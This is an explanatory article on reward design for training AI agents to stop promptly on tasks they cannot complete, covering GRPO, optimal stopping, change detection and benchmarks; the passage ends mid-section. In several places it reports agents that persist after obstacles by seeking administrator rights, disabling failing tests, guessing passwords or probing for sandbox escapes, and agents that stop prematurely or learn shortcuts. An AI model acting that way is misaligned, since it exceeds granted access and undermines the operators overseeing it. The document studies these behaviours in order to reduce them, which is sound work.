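# How to Reward AI Agents for Stopping in Time on Tasks They Cannot Complete

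## What a timely stop is and why success-only rewards do not teach it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, querying a database or editing a file. It reads the environment's response to each action and uses it to choose the next. One action and its response make up a turn. The full sequence of turns in one attempt is a trajectory, or run, and the part of a run up to a given turn is a prefix. Most agents have a budget, such as a maximum number of turns, and a run that reaches the maximum ends even if the task is unfinished.

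Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result and gives it a numerical reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses a success-only reward, typically 1 if a test or a check of the final state succeeds and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) with the highest average reward over a fixed collection of tasks. According to the paper, this method depends on the tasks being achievable.

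Outside training, some tasks cannot be completed, for example because a permission is missing, a service is gone, or the thing the user wants does not exist. A good agent would then take the stop action by ending the run and reporting that it cannot do the task. It is hard to reward this without also teaching the agent to give up on tasks it could have finished.

### A migration with a read-only account

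A coding agent has at most 40 turns to migrate a database, that is, to move its records into a new table layout. It spends five turns reading the old layout and writing a migration script. At turn 6 it runs the script, and the database rejects the first write. The cause could be a lock that clears in a minute, so the agent tries again at turn 7, but the write still fails. At turn 8 it checks its permissions and finds that its account is read-only. According to a notice, all permissions are frozen until the next day, long after the run must end, so nobody can grant it write access in time.

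At turn 9 the agent can stop, report the obstacle and hand the script to someone with write access, or it can use the remaining 31 turns.

### Impossible for whom?

An agent can fail for different reasons, and whether it was right to stop depends on the reason. Some tasks are impossible for anyone. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that run into obstacles, includes repair jobs in which the reported bug is already absent. More skill or access would not help because there is no bug to fix, so the agent should report the mismatch between the bug report and the code.

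The migration is a sensible task, and a colleague with write access would finish it. This agent can't because of its set-up, meaning its tools, permissions and budget. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must process a payment but has no payment tool. A budget can also rule out a task. Even with write access, the migration might be easy in 40 turns but impossible in ten.

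Other tasks are possible in the set-up but beyond the agent's ability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a first serious run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not solve the task even occasionally.

An infeasible task is one the agent cannot complete with what it has, such as the absent bug or the read-only migration. A task that is merely too hard is different, because training can improve an agent's skill but cannot give the account write access. Stopping on a problem beyond its present skill may be sensible today, but if training rewards the stop, the agent may never learn to solve the problem. Scores do not separate the two cases, since eight failures on a hard task look the same as eight failures on an infeasible one. Whoever designs the reward therefore has to know from some other source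 which tasks are infeasible.

### When the agent could have known

The migration was infeasible before turn 1, since the account never had write access. This became evident at turn 8, and the agent may act on it at turn 9, later, or never. In another run, an administrator might withdraw write access at turn 5. The task then becomes infeasible partway through, and an agent that first tries to write at turn 6 cannot know sooner. Budgets can have a similar effect. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate the budget a task will need, stresses that feasibility changes turn by turn.

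A fair judgement of the agent starts from the evident turn, t*, which is the first turn after which the agent's own observations are enough to conclude that the task is infeasible. Chen and colleagues count a first error only as contact with the obstacle, not as enough evidence. For a folder that the agent may not change, they also require that the agent has checked who owns the files or has tried to change the permissions and failed. By that standard, the refusal at turn 6 of the migration is contact, and t* is turn 8. Nobody can fault the agent for turns 1 to 7, even though they were futile in hindsight.

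A timely stop comes soon after t*. The detection delay is the number of turns between t* and the stop, so if t* is turn 8, a stop at turn 9 has a delay of 1 and a stop at turn 25 has a delay of 17. Chen and colleagues call stopping before t* premature handoff and continuing too long after it over-persistence.

### What bad timing costs

A late stop wastes compute. In the payment example, Cheng and colleagues found that a run that continued until it failed used more than ten times as much compute as one that stopped early. A second problem is harder to measure. An agent that keeps working after exhausting the permitted routes will sometimes try routes that nobody permitted. The agent with the protected folder went on to seek administrator rights and to disable the failing test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same tendency. Earlier models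 stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while a new model for long-running work often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of its sandbox. In the migration, the agent might search configuration files for another account's password.

An agent that stops too early can fail a task it could have completed. If a temporary lock had caused the refusal at turn 6, stopping immediately would have abandoned a migration that needed one retry. Stopping a run that would have succeeded is called a false abort. It is easy to miss because the agent leaves a plausible report about an obstacle instead of the long log of pointless turns that a late stop produces, and nobody finds the mistake unless someone runs the task again.

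Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run once the model declares the task impossible. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on runs that would have failed, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. The savings might have been larger if the models had not tended to recognise failure late.

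### Scoring runs against each other

A widely used training method for such agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. As Verma describes the loop, the trainer draws a task, has the current agent attempt it several times, scores every attempt, and compares each score with the average of its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write it as

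A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is the reward of run i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Older methods train a second network to predict how well a run should do. GRPO needs no such network, and because all the runs in a group face the same task, the comparison cancels out how hard the task was.

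Suppose the migration account has write access and two of eight runs succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Now suppose the account is read-only. One run stops at turn 9 with an accurate report, and the other seven continue to turn 40, one of them searching for a password along the way. All eight rewards are 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0.

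| How the run ended | Advantage, with write access | Advantage, read-only account |
|---|---|---|
| Migration complete | +1.73 | cannot happen |
| Stop with a report at turn 9 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Failure at turn 40 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Failure at turn 40 after a search for a password | −0.58 | 0 |

The trainer has run 289 turns on the read-only account, but the group contributes nothing to the update, so the agent becomes no more likely to stop at turn 9 and no less likely to look for passwords.

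This effect also occurs on solvable tasks, where He and colleagues call it advantage collapse. They measured it in 28–45% of training batches on mathematical reasoning. On solvable tasks it is partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues show that if each run succeeds with probability p and the group has G runs, all the rewards are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.05 that is about 66% with eight runs and 19% with 32, so a larger group helps but takes more compute. On an infeasible task p is exactly 0, so the rewards are always equal, whatever the group size.

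Any method that learns from the total reward of a run, including GRPO, has this problem, because the stop at turn 9 and the failure at turn 40 both get a reward of 0.

### Why the agent learns to carry on

The same agent also trains on solvable tasks, where a success-only reward discourages stopping. A run that ends in a stop gets a reward of 0, the lowest possible, so its advantage is never positive. The advantage is zero when every other run of the same task fails and negative when at least one succeeds. Across a whole training set, the reward therefore either discourages stopping or has no effect on it.

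The usual GRPO formula, as given in He et al., can make this worse because it divides each run's contribution by its length. If turns are about equally long, each token in a nine-turn run gets more than four times the weight of a token in a 40-turn run with the same advantage. So when another run in the group succeeds, the short run that gave up is penalized more per token than longer failed runs.

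*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about question answering. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Similarly, for an agent at turn 9, the expected reward for continuing equals its chance of success, while the reward for stopping is 0. The two are equal only when that chance is exactly zero, and the agent's choice then depends on what it learned from solvable tasks.

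How far that habit carries over to infeasible tasks is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training for completion. This fits the arithmetic above, but it is an inference, because they tested finished models and did not vary the training.

Some known remedies for advantage collapse do not help with timing. He and colleagues add artificial rewards to a collapsed group so that its standard deviation is no longer zero. With one artificial reward of 0.1 alongside the eight zeros, every real run has an advantage of about −0.35, so the run that stops promptly gets the same advantage as the one that searches for a password.

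Partial credit is a more serious candidate. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a training set-up for agents that use tools, gives failed runs up to 0.3 for the share of required actions they carried out. Without this term, 38% of its training tasks would show no differences in reward. Liu and colleagues similarly reward completed subtasks, and count a subtask if the agent reached the right state at any time in the run. Under that rule, an extra turn can never lower a failed run's score and may raise it. In the read-only account task, a run that continued and completed one more subtask on a local copy would score higher than the run that stopped at turn 9. On infeasible tasks, success-only rewards give an agent no reason to prefer stopping or continuing, while this sort of partial credit gives it a mild reason to continue.

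Trainers can also leave out infeasible tasks, which is a reasonable way to build skill. In *Explorer-Zero*, a second model invents the training tasks, and the difficulty-based part of that model's reward falls to zero when the agent never solves the task. The agent therefore gets little practice on tasks where it should stop.

However, there is an argument for keeping the success-only reward. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) compares it with a reward that also penalises wrong answers and gives 0 for no answer, using reasoning problems under a fixed budget. With the penalty, a model that is still mostly wrong scores better on average by not answering, so it may stop trying before it has learned to solve anything. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the success-only reward always led to a solver that attempts everything and succeeds. With the penalty, a solver that began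 by attempting a quarter of the problems ended up attempting none, while one that began by attempting half recovered. In the paper's experiments, the penalty led to fewer correct submissions and longer runs, and more runs hit the limit.

Rewarding an agent for stopping carries the same danger. The paper shows that a reward of ρ for not submitting is equivalent, after rescaling, to a penalty of ρ/(1 − ρ) for a wrong answer, so a reward of 0.2 for stopping works like a penalty of 0.25 for trying and failing. That penalty is appropriate for the read-only account, but it can end learning on a task that is merely too hard for now.

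## Working out when an agent should stop

After turn 8 of the migration the choice is easy. After turn 7 it is harder, because two failed writes could still mean either a temporary lock or missing permissions, and the agent must try again or stop. Mathematicians call deciding when to quit, when each further attempt has a cost, an optimal stopping problem. Solving a simple version gives the designer a standard for a well-timed stop and shows the separate effects of the stop reward r and the step cost c.

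### The value of one more turn

Let p be the probability that the task is doable, given the evidence so far. Suppose each turn finishes a doable task with probability h and never finishes an infeasible one. Success earns a reward of 1, stopping earns r, and every turn except stopping reduces the reward by c.

An agent that stops now receives r. If it takes one more turn, and stops if that turn fails, it can expect

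p·h + (1 − p·h)·r − c

Subtracting r from this leaves p·h·(1 − r) − c, so one more turn is worth taking when

p·h·(1 − r) > c

The left side is the chance that the turn finishes the task, multiplied by what finishing pays over and above a stop.

A failed turn also lowers p, since failure is certain on an infeasible task and only likely on a doable one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

p′ = p·(1 − h) / (1 − p·h)

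The numerator is the chance that the task is doable and the turn fails, and the denominator is the chance that the turn fails whether or not the task is doable. Each failure multiplies the odds that the task is doable, p/(1 − p), by 1 − h.

Suppose 70% of the tasks an agent meets are doable and each turn has a 25% chance of finishing a doable one, so p = 0.7 and h = 0.25. After one failed turn p falls to 0.64, after two to 0.57, and after eleven to 0.09. With r = 0.2 and c = 0.02, another turn is worth taking as long as p·h exceeds 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. Since p·h is 0.029 after ten failures and 0.022 after eleven, the agent should stop after the eleventh.

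| Stop reward r | Step cost c | The agent stops after | p at the stop | Runs that end in a false abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 12 failed turns | 0.07 | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 11 failed turns | 0.09 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 9 failed turns | 0.15 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 7 failed turns | 0.24 | 9.3% |
| 0.2 | 0 | never stops early | – | 0% |

The value of p at which an agent stops is also the share of its stops that abandon a doable task. An agent that stops at p = 0.24 makes this mistake about one time in four, but stopping there is still the right choice if 0.05 is the correct penalty for a turn.

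The bottom row matters most for reward design. When c = 0, the left side of the inequality is above zero as long as success is possible, so another turn is always worth taking because the stop reward will still be available later. An agent with 40 turns does best to work through turn 39 and stop on turn 40 for the 0.2. A flat stop reward therefore teaches an agent to declare a task infeasible, but not to do so early. On the read-only account, p drops to 0 after turn 8. With c = 0, the agent then gets 0.2 whether it stops at turn 9 or turn 40, while any positive c makes turn 9 the better choice.

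The stop reward r mostly changes how much doubt the agent needs before it quits. If r is too high, the agent should not start at all. With p = 0.7, h = 0.25 and c = 0.02, this happens once r passes about 0.89. Choosing r and c for a real training run raises further problems, which are covered in the section on the reward.

The rule also depends on accurate values of p and h. If the agent starts from p = 0.95 when the true value is 0.7, it stops after 18 failed turns instead of 11, so an overconfident agent can follow the rule exactly and still stop late. If h is 0.1, the right number of failed turns rises from 11 to 19, because each failure is weaker evidence. A real agent needs a way to estimate these chances from an unfinished run, such as the turn-by-turn forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected.

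### When looking one turn ahead is enough

The inequality compares stopping now with stopping one turn later. It does not account for longer plans, such as trying five more times, but in this model they make no difference. Each failure lowers p and leaves h unchanged, so p·h only falls. If the next turn is not worth taking, each later turn is worth even less, so a longer plan loses on every turn.

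*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, shows more generally that the one-step rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a fixed last stage. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the observations. The proof works backward from the last stage. One of the chapter's exercises, which it attributes to a 1967 paper by Chew, is the model above with r = 0. An object may or may not be in a box, each search subtracts c from the reward, and finding the object adds 1.

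Real tasks often don't meet the condition. The migration agent's first five turns are preparation and can't finish the job, so h is 0 on each of them. An agent that looks only one turn ahead would quit before turn 1 and collect 0.2. But the five turns reduce the reward by only 0.10 in total, and the attempts that follow are worth 0.62 on average with the numbers above. Starting is therefore worth 0.52 on average, which is more than 0.2, so the agent should start.

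The chapter points out that if the one-step comparison favours continuing, then continuing is optimal, since at least one plan beats stopping now. The comparison can be wrong only when it favours stopping. An agent can therefore use this comparison, which takes little computation, until it favours stopping, and look further ahead only then. For a coding agent, looking further ahead means checking whether any complete attempt, including its preparation, is worth all the turns it would take.

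### Turns already spent

The number of turns so far does not appear in the inequality because the n·c charged for the first n turns is the same whether the agent stops now or later, so it cancels. The textbook chapter has the same cancellation in a problem about proofreading, where each reading costs c₁ and each misprint left in the text costs c₂. The reader should stop when the number of misprints the next reading is expected to catch falls to c₁/c₂ or below, however many readings came before. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, likewise leaves out past steps when deciding whether a small model should hand a half-written answer to a stronger one.

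Turns an agent has already used are what economists call a sunk cost, and they should affect its decision to stop only through what they leave behind. Failures lower p, finished work may raise h, and both use up the budget. An agent that discovers at turn 30 of 40 that its account is read-only has no more reason to use its remaining turns than one that discovers this at turn 8. A half-finished migration is a reason to continue if it makes success more likely, but not because of the effort already put into it.

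In practice c may also grow during a run, because a language model has to process a longer transcript at each turn. Later turns are then harder to justify because the next turn costs more, not because of how much the run has already cost.

### The value of finding out

At turn 8 the migration agent checked its permissions instead of trying the write again. The simple model does not account for this kind of action. A check cannot complete the migration, so the one-step comparison counts it only as a loss of c.

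Suppose the check settles whether the account can write. If it can, the agent keeps trying, needs four attempts on average, and can expect about 1 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.92. If it can't, the agent stops and receives 0.2. After two failed writes p is 0.57, so the check is worth

0.57 × 0.92 + 0.43 × 0.2 − 0.02 ≈ 0.59

From the same point, retrying blindly and stopping after the eleventh failure is worth 0.50, and stopping at once is worth 0.20. Checking is worth more than either, even though the check itself cannot complete the task. A check would still be worth 0.24 after eleven failures, when an agent following the one-step rule would stop. In this example, checking is better than stopping immediately whenever p is above about 0.03.

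The check has value because the agent can act differently depending on the result, even though checking does not make success more likely on average. Shaikh proves that the belief in success is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The same is true in the simple model, where the belief p is 0.7 before the first turn. The turn succeeds with probability 0.175, which raises the belief to 1. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.636, so its expected value after the turn is 0.175 × 1 + 0.825 × 0.636 ≈ 0.7. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if the stock price is as likely to fall as to rise.

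In Shaikh's problem, a simple rule that compares handing over now with finishing alone ignores the value of working a little longer and handing over later. The exact solution includes that value by working backward from the last step. At each step, it compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from working one more step and then choosing optimally, and takes the smaller. If the signals along the way are independent given the outcome, the best policy is to hand over when the agent's belief about the outcome crosses a threshold, which changes from step to step.

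The benefit of the full calculation has been shown only mathematically, so how much it would help in practice is unclear. Shaikh tested a handover rule on a pair of code-writing models and confirmed two of three predictions made in advance, but the test used a constant threshold rather than the full calculation.

Current models also may not make such calculations unprompted. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tests this with a small puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize that shrinks with time. The agent can guess a box or spend time verifying one. It should guess when its confidence in a box exceeds the fraction of the prize left after one delay, and otherwise verify the likeliest box. Even small models could reason about this trade-off in the puzzle, but models struggled with it on two more realistic problems until they had help.

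### Stopping in the middle of an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stopping rule to language models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. It treats each token as an action and adds an abstention action, which ends the text and gives a fixed reward that corresponds to r. A correct final answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and there is no penalty per token. The value of a prefix is therefore the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and the model abstains when that value falls below the abstention reward.

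Ideally, the model would compare r with the value of continuing, given that it can still abstain later. But that value depends on when the model will abstain, which depends on the value. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity by using the value of the original model, which never abstains.

Their Proposition 4.2 shows that, with exact values, the rule earns at least as much on average as either never abstaining or always abstaining. It earns strictly more than never abstaining if the original model can reach a prefix with a value below r. This is because the rule replaces only continuations worth less than r.

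The comparison with a single decision at a fixed position k is less clean. Proposition 4.4 gives

reward of the rule ≥ reward of deciding at k − E[ recovery surplus ]

If the rule would have abstained before k and the run would have recovered by k, the recovery surplus is the amount by which the recovered value exceeds r. Otherwise it is zero. A model that abstains at the first low value can therefore do worse than one that waits, but by at most the surplus. The surplus is also zero if the fixed decision comes before any text, or if runs with a low value never recover by k.

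Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with a small network that estimates the value from the model's internal activity. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, they measured accuracy on the 10% of problems the model answered after abstaining on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best decision from the prompt alone | Best decision after 100 tokens | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
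| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The rule is clearly better than a single early decision at separating good runs from bad ones. At this level of abstention, it saved 92–95% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt, but when the model abstained on one problem in ten, it saved only 63–86% as many.

However, abstaining on 90% of problems gives up many correct answers. Qwen answers ten problems in a hundred and gets about nine right, but it would get 43 right if it answered them all. Roughly 34 of its 90 abstentions are therefore false aborts. Under the paper's reward, abstaining this often scores higher than answering everything only if each abstention earns more than about 0.38. For Phi-3, which rarely succeeds, the threshold is about 0.11.

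### Does the rule carry over to agents?

Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is the best possible under three conditions (Proposition 4.7). The values must be exact, training must not penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, and, most importantly, the original model must already be optimal among models that never abstain.

In the proof, the value of a prefix under an optimal model equals the reward of the best text that could follow it. This makes sense when the model writes every token itself, since nothing stops an optimal model from writing the best continuation. It also means the value never changes during a run. With a reward of 1 or 0, an optimal model writes a correct answer if it can and otherwise abstains before the first token, so in the case the theorem covers, there is never a reason to stop midway.

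An agent does not control the replies to its commands. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an account has write access, that a free check would reveal whether it does, and that the migration always succeeds if it does. The best agent that never stops has a value of 0.15. With r = 0.2, an agent that follows the rule stops at once and gets 0.2. An agent that checks first, and stops only if the account is read-only, gets 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. This example meets every condition of Proposition 4.7 except the one that excludes evidence from the environment, and the rule is no longer optimal. The difference of 0.12 between the two agents is the recovery surplus.

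The gap can be large even without a check. In the earlier example, p = 0.7, h = 0.25, r = 0.2 and the limit is 40 turns. If turns are free, the chance of eventual success falls below 0.2 after eight failures, so the rule stops the agent there, although the agent could use its remaining turns and still collect r at the end. With a step cost of 0.02, the natural extension of the rule is to subtract future step costs from the value of continuing. That value assumes the agent never stops, so it counts many wasted turns on infeasible tasks and falls below 0.2 after two failures, whereas the best time to stop is after eleven failures.

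The weaker guarantees still hold for agents. The argument for Proposition 4.2 uses only the average reward from a given point onward, whether the randomness comes from the model's tokens or a database's replies. Stopping when the value is below r is still better than never stopping, provided the estimate is right. The bound in Proposition 4.4 holds for the same reason, but the recovery surplus will often be larger for agents, because a single reply can rescue a run that looked hopeless. An agent should therefore compare r with the value of continuing with the option to stop later. An estimate from runs of an agent that never stops will be too low and will make the agent stop too early.

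Davidov and colleagues mention another limit of their set-up: r is the same everywhere. They suggest letting it depend on the state of the run. In the migration, stopping with a working script to hand over is worth more than stopping with nothing, but a fixed r rewards both equally.

### When a task becomes impossible partway through

So far the task was either doable or infeasible from the start. A task can also become infeasible partway through, for example if an administrator withdraws write access at turn 5, and the agent then has to notice the change. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, declaring a change immediately avoids any delay but produces a false alarm, meaning a declaration made before the change occurs. The aim is to keep the average delay short while limiting false alarms.

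The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the standard solution in the early 1960s for the case where the time of the change has a known probability distribution. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, gives his loss as

P(T < ν) + λ·E[(T − ν)⁺]

where ν is the time of the change, T is the time of the alarm, and (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came early. The first term is the probability of a false alarm, and λ is the price of each turn of delay. If the change is equally likely at every turn, given that it has not happened yet, then the best policy is to raise the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most α.

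Imagine that the migration copies records in batches, one write per turn. While the account has access, locks make 10% of writes fail. Without access, every write fails. At each turn there is a 2% chance that someone withdraws access. After a successful write, the agent knows it had access a moment ago. Each failure in a row then raises the probability that access is gone:

| Failures in a row | Probability that access is gone |
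|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99.6% |

With a 95% threshold, the agent stops after three failures. One failure is weak evidence, so retrying is sensible. A successful write removes the suspicion completely.

Because of that last feature, looking one turn ahead is no longer enough. With λ at 0.02, waiting one turn adds a penalty of 0.02 if access has already gone, and it lowers the false-alarm risk only if access disappears on that turn. An agent that compared only these two effects would stop after two failures, with a 30% risk of a false alarm. But another write might succeed, and if it fails, the risk drops to 4%. That information is worth more than the expected penalty of 0.014 for waiting. The same reasoning justifies a fourth attempt. After four failures the remaining risk, 0.4%, is smaller than the penalty for another turn, so the agent should stop. If the agent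 can check its permissions, a one-turn check can replace most of this counting.

The solution depends on quantities that a designer rarely knows, such as the 2% chance of losing access. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), Shiryaev's statistic approaches a simpler one, Shiryaev–Roberts, as the chance of a change per turn goes to zero. Another classical method, CUSUM, needs no prior probability. It keeps a running total of evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents by tracking how surprising each part of a run is. When an alarm goes off, the system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint instead of ending the run.

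Shiryaev's two errors differ slightly from the ones that matter for a stop reward. He measures delay from the turn when access disappears, while detection delay is measured from the evident turn t*. When the evidence is statistical, t* can be defined as the turn when the probability reaches a threshold. With the 95% threshold above, that is the turn of the third failure. A false alarm is also not always a false abort. If the agent stops at turn 20, access would have disappeared at turn 25, and the migration needed 30 turns, then the alarm came too soon but the run could not have succeeded.

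## Building tasks that are impossible from a known turn

To reward an agent for stopping on time, a trainer needs to know which tasks are infeasible and at which turn that becomes evident. Ordinary training sets record neither. Designers can infer these labels from failed runs, as the next section explains, but a run may fail only because the agent lacked skill. The labels are more reliable when designers create the obstacle themselves, by removing a tool or breaking the environment, or when they choose puzzles where a program can prove that no solution is left.

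### Removing a tool the task needs

Cheng and colleagues automate the removal of tools in a pipeline called FeasiGen, which has three steps.

1. Collect solvable tasks with a closed tool set, meaning that the agent can use only the tools on a fixed list. The pipeline starts from 2,327 such tasks in four public datasets, which include function calls, web services and simulated customer service for shops and airlines.
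2. Find the critical tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt every task, and the pipeline picks out the tools that appear in all the successful runs. Suppose one run of a payment task used a customer lookup and the payment tool, and the others used an order search and the payment tool. Only the payment tool is critical.
3. Remove the critical tools from the list.

The pipeline keeps a task only if all three models solve it with the same critical tools, which leaves 1,036 infeasible tasks.

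Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to judge, before acting, whether the listed tools were enough, and to reply with a stop signal if they were not. GPT-5.5 did best but still attempted 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model attempted 73.9%. Larger Qwen3.5 models stopped more often, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stopped less often than the 70-billion-parameter version.

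Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the tasks when it worked alone, but with only 2.6% when it wrote a plan for GPT-OSS-120B to carry out. The planner has to list what the task requires before either model calls a tool, which may expose what is missing. However, the planner pairs ran only on infeasible tasks, where a system that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

Removing a tool does not prove that the task is infeasible. Step 2 always finds the tools a task needs, because they appear in every successful run. But it also finds tools that all three models merely preferred, and there may be a way to complete the task without those. Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the 15 exceptions, an equivalent tool remained. For example, the pipeline had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two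 others, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. If a trainer used these tasks as they are, about one in twenty would reward the agent for quitting a task it could complete.

A model might also complete the task from memory. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 runs that they had counted as successes despite the missing tools, and in 91 the model had written an answer without calling any required tool. It is unclear how many of the answers were right, because the paper's counts of successes without the tools equal its counts of all runs that carried on. Either way, a checker for such tasks should look for the effect of the tool, such as a changed record, instead of a plausible final answer.

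The method has two further limits for a coding agent like the one in the migration. First, the agent usually has a command line, so its tool set is not really closed. If the designer deletes the migration program, the agent can write another. A read-only account is a stronger obstacle because the database rejects every write, whichever program sends it. Second, the agent can read the list of tools before turn 1, so t* is 0 on every FeasiGen task. These tasks can therefore teach an agent to decline at the start but not to stop partway.

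### Breaking the environment and dating the evidence

To put t* later, the obstacle has to come to light through the agent's own actions. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, ImpasseBench, from 102 solvable repair tasks in ten Python projects. They inject twelve faults, of which six are persistent barriers that only outside help can remove:

- a read-only file system
- no space left to write
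- source files the agent can't read
- source files the agent can't change
- a missing package that the agent can't install
- a sandbox that stops responding early in the run

Of the other six, three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, two go away after a retry, and one is the absent bug described earlier.

Each fault comes with a card that lists the evidence an agent needs, and a program compares every command and reply in the run against the card. The evident turn is then

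t* = the first turn t at which F(t) ≥ k, D(t) = 1 and R(t) = 1

F(t) is the length of the longest streak of calls up to turn t that failed in the expected way, and k is the length the card requires. D(t) becomes 1 once the agent has seen the cause. R(t) becomes 1 once a required recovery attempt has failed, and is always 1 for faults that require none. For the missing package, the agent must see an import error that names the package and then fail to install it. For the dead sandbox, k is 3, because one of the temporary faults produces the same connection error twice and then clears.

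The designer therefore chooses the fault, but t* comes from the log of each run, since one agent may check who owns a file at turn 3 and another at turn 12. Chen and colleagues point out that meeting the rules does not prove that repair is impossible. For the persistent barriers, the claim of impossibility depends on how the designers built the sandbox, and it covers only permitted routes. An agent that guessed the administrator's password might still get through.

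Chen and colleagues ran eight models for up to 80 steps each and analysed 19,371 runs. Under persistent barriers, 98.6% of runs reached t*, at about step 7.5 on average, so the agents rarely lacked evidence, but most kept going.

| Model | Repairs solved with no fault | Tool calls after t* | Runs that hit the limit | Runs that hit the limit, with an escalation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
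| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% |

Coding skill does not explain the pattern, because the two weakest coders also stopped early, usually by submitting their work as unverified. The last column comes from a second set of runs, in which the agents also had a tool that ends the run and files a request for help, and were told to use it for lasting faults. With this tool, the average number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after t*, such as a guessed password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. No model was retrained, so much of the over-persistence came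 from the lack of an accepted way to stop.

The tool also caused some premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed temporarily, nine runs of GPT-5.6 Terra and one of Kimi K2.5 asked for help without having a repair, although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls. Terra's success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The benchmark can reveal these premature handoffs only because it includes temporary faults.

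The benchmark would work less well for training than for testing. Most persistent barriers exist from the start of the run, so t* clusters around step 7 or 8. A model trained on the benchmark could earn nearly the same reward by learning to stop at about step 8 whenever something has gone wrong.

### Why each infeasible task needs a solvable twin

The remedy is to pair each infeasible task with a solvable twin that looks the same until the evident turn. In both versions of the migration, the database rejects the writes at turns 6 and 7 with the same message. At turn 8, the permission check shows a read-only account in one version and write access in the other, where the write at turn 9 succeeds because a lock has cleared.

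Without the twin, a stop reward r and a step penalty c encourage the agent to use whichever feature distinguishes infeasible tasks earliest. If every infeasible migration mentions a "replica database" and no solvable one does, the agent can stop at turn 1. With c = 0.02, that earns 0.16 more reward than stopping at turn 9, so training favours the shortcut over the permission check.

When twins appear in equal numbers, an agent that takes the shortcut of stopping before t* gets r on both versions. The two versions look the same until t*, so the agent cannot tell earlier which one it has. If it waits for the evidence, it gets r on the infeasible version and succeeds on the solvable one with some probability s. Ignoring step penalties, waiting earns (s + r)/2 on average, which is better than the shortcut whenever s is greater than r.

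Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRT* that models do learn such shortcuts. They studied a related problem, teaching a model to recognise when it has enough information to answer. Their model stops because it is ready to answer, whereas an agent on an infeasible task stops because it can't finish, but the training pairs have the same structure. In their main example, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, a separate model attempts a diagnosis several times, and its success rate determines the label for the conversation so far.

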